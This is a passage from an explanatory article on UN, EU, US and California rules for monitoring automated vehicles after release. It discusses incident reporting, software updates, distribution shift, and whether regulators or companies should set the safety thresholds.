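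UN officials are also drafting guidance on the new rules, including reporting templates with thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under wording proposed in May, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but would not have to take corrective action after each one. Two older UN regulations already apply. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and Werling and colleagues cite its requirement for field monitoring. Regulation 156 covers software updates and requires the manufacturer to work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to get the approval extended.

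The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is in force and covers vehicles that serve a defined area or a fixed route, as well as automated parking. The manufacturer must report

- without delay, any collision in which someone needs medical help, an airbag deploys or damage exceeds a certain threshold
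- within a month, problems it needs to remedy, such as driving outside the design domain or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary
- every year, evidence that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before release.

The yearly report comes closest to a legal duty to look for distribution shift. A manufacturer that uses its own test parameters instead of the regulation's standard ones must also use field data to support the assumptions behind them. But the regulation doesn't specify how large a difference counts as inconsistent, or which statistical test to use.

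The EU regulation refers to UN Regulation 156 for software updates and requires each recorded event to identify the software version, so investigators can separate evidence about one version from evidence about another. If the system keeps learning in operation, the manufacturer must document how it processes the data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking from 24 March 2026, including a process for assessing planned changes to the design domain, but left the reporting duties unchanged.

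In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority has to approve new driving software before release. Once a manufacturer decides a safety defect exists, it has five working days to notify NHTSA, which is how Waymo's recalls became public. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) sought a three-year extension of its crash-reporting rules for automated driving systems, with fewer requirements. In a later notice, it asked for a "reinstatement" instead, which suggests the earlier clearance to collect the reports had expired.

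The UN forum has also produced a parallel global regulation, GTR 26, for countries in a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It does not automatically become American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country takes such rules through its own national process and can decline to adopt them if it gives written reasons. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and continuous monitoring. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

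California requires self-driving companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict where they drive. The department banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, for example. Since July 2026, the state law AB 1777 has also let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices give the state evidence that doesn't depend on the company's own monitoring.

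### Who should set the limits?

The EU rules contain some exact limits. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h in a town must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. This limit covers how the car may behave in a particular situation, but not how far conditions on the road may differ from those in the test data.

The EU regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers can use another measure if they justify it. Even if the target were binding, checking it would take too long to give early warning of a problem. Under the failure-free formula, a system needs about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. The EU generally allows at most 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle, except those that only park themselves. A fleet of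 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

There are good reasons not to impose a common limit on shift itself. The same statistical distance can be harmless or dangerous, as the examples of festive lights and missing ice showed. The distance also depends on how a company describes its data, so a legal maximum would reward companies for choosing descriptions that hide the difference. A limit designed for one kind of system could also be unsuitable for another. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether end-to-end models need separate rules, partly because the causes of their errors are hard to trace.

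A company that sets its own threshold has a financial interest in choosing one that rarely stops its service. Auditors can check that it follows its procedures, and EU authorities can question its acceptance criteria, but neither can easily compare companies without a common measure. A Dutch proposal from October 2026 would rely even more on companies' own procedures. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, companies would have a management system for AI that covers data, testing and changes, and would not need a new approval for each model update. That would speed up repairs, but it would make the company's own pre-release checks the main protection against an update that makes driving worse.

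Regulators could set limits on outcomes instead. In October, the European Commission presented work on common safety indicators to the UN group. The work used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple, common measure can therefore indicate danger, but the drivers were human and the test did not produce a limit for a fleet.

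Entries into closed roads would be easier to regulate because authorities know where many closures are. They could set a maximum rate and let each company choose the internal alarm thresholds it uses to stay below that rate. They could also require companies to file those thresholds before release. The robotaxi company might still choose a poor threshold for closed ramps, but it could not raise that threshold from five entries to six after the fifth without the authorities knowing.
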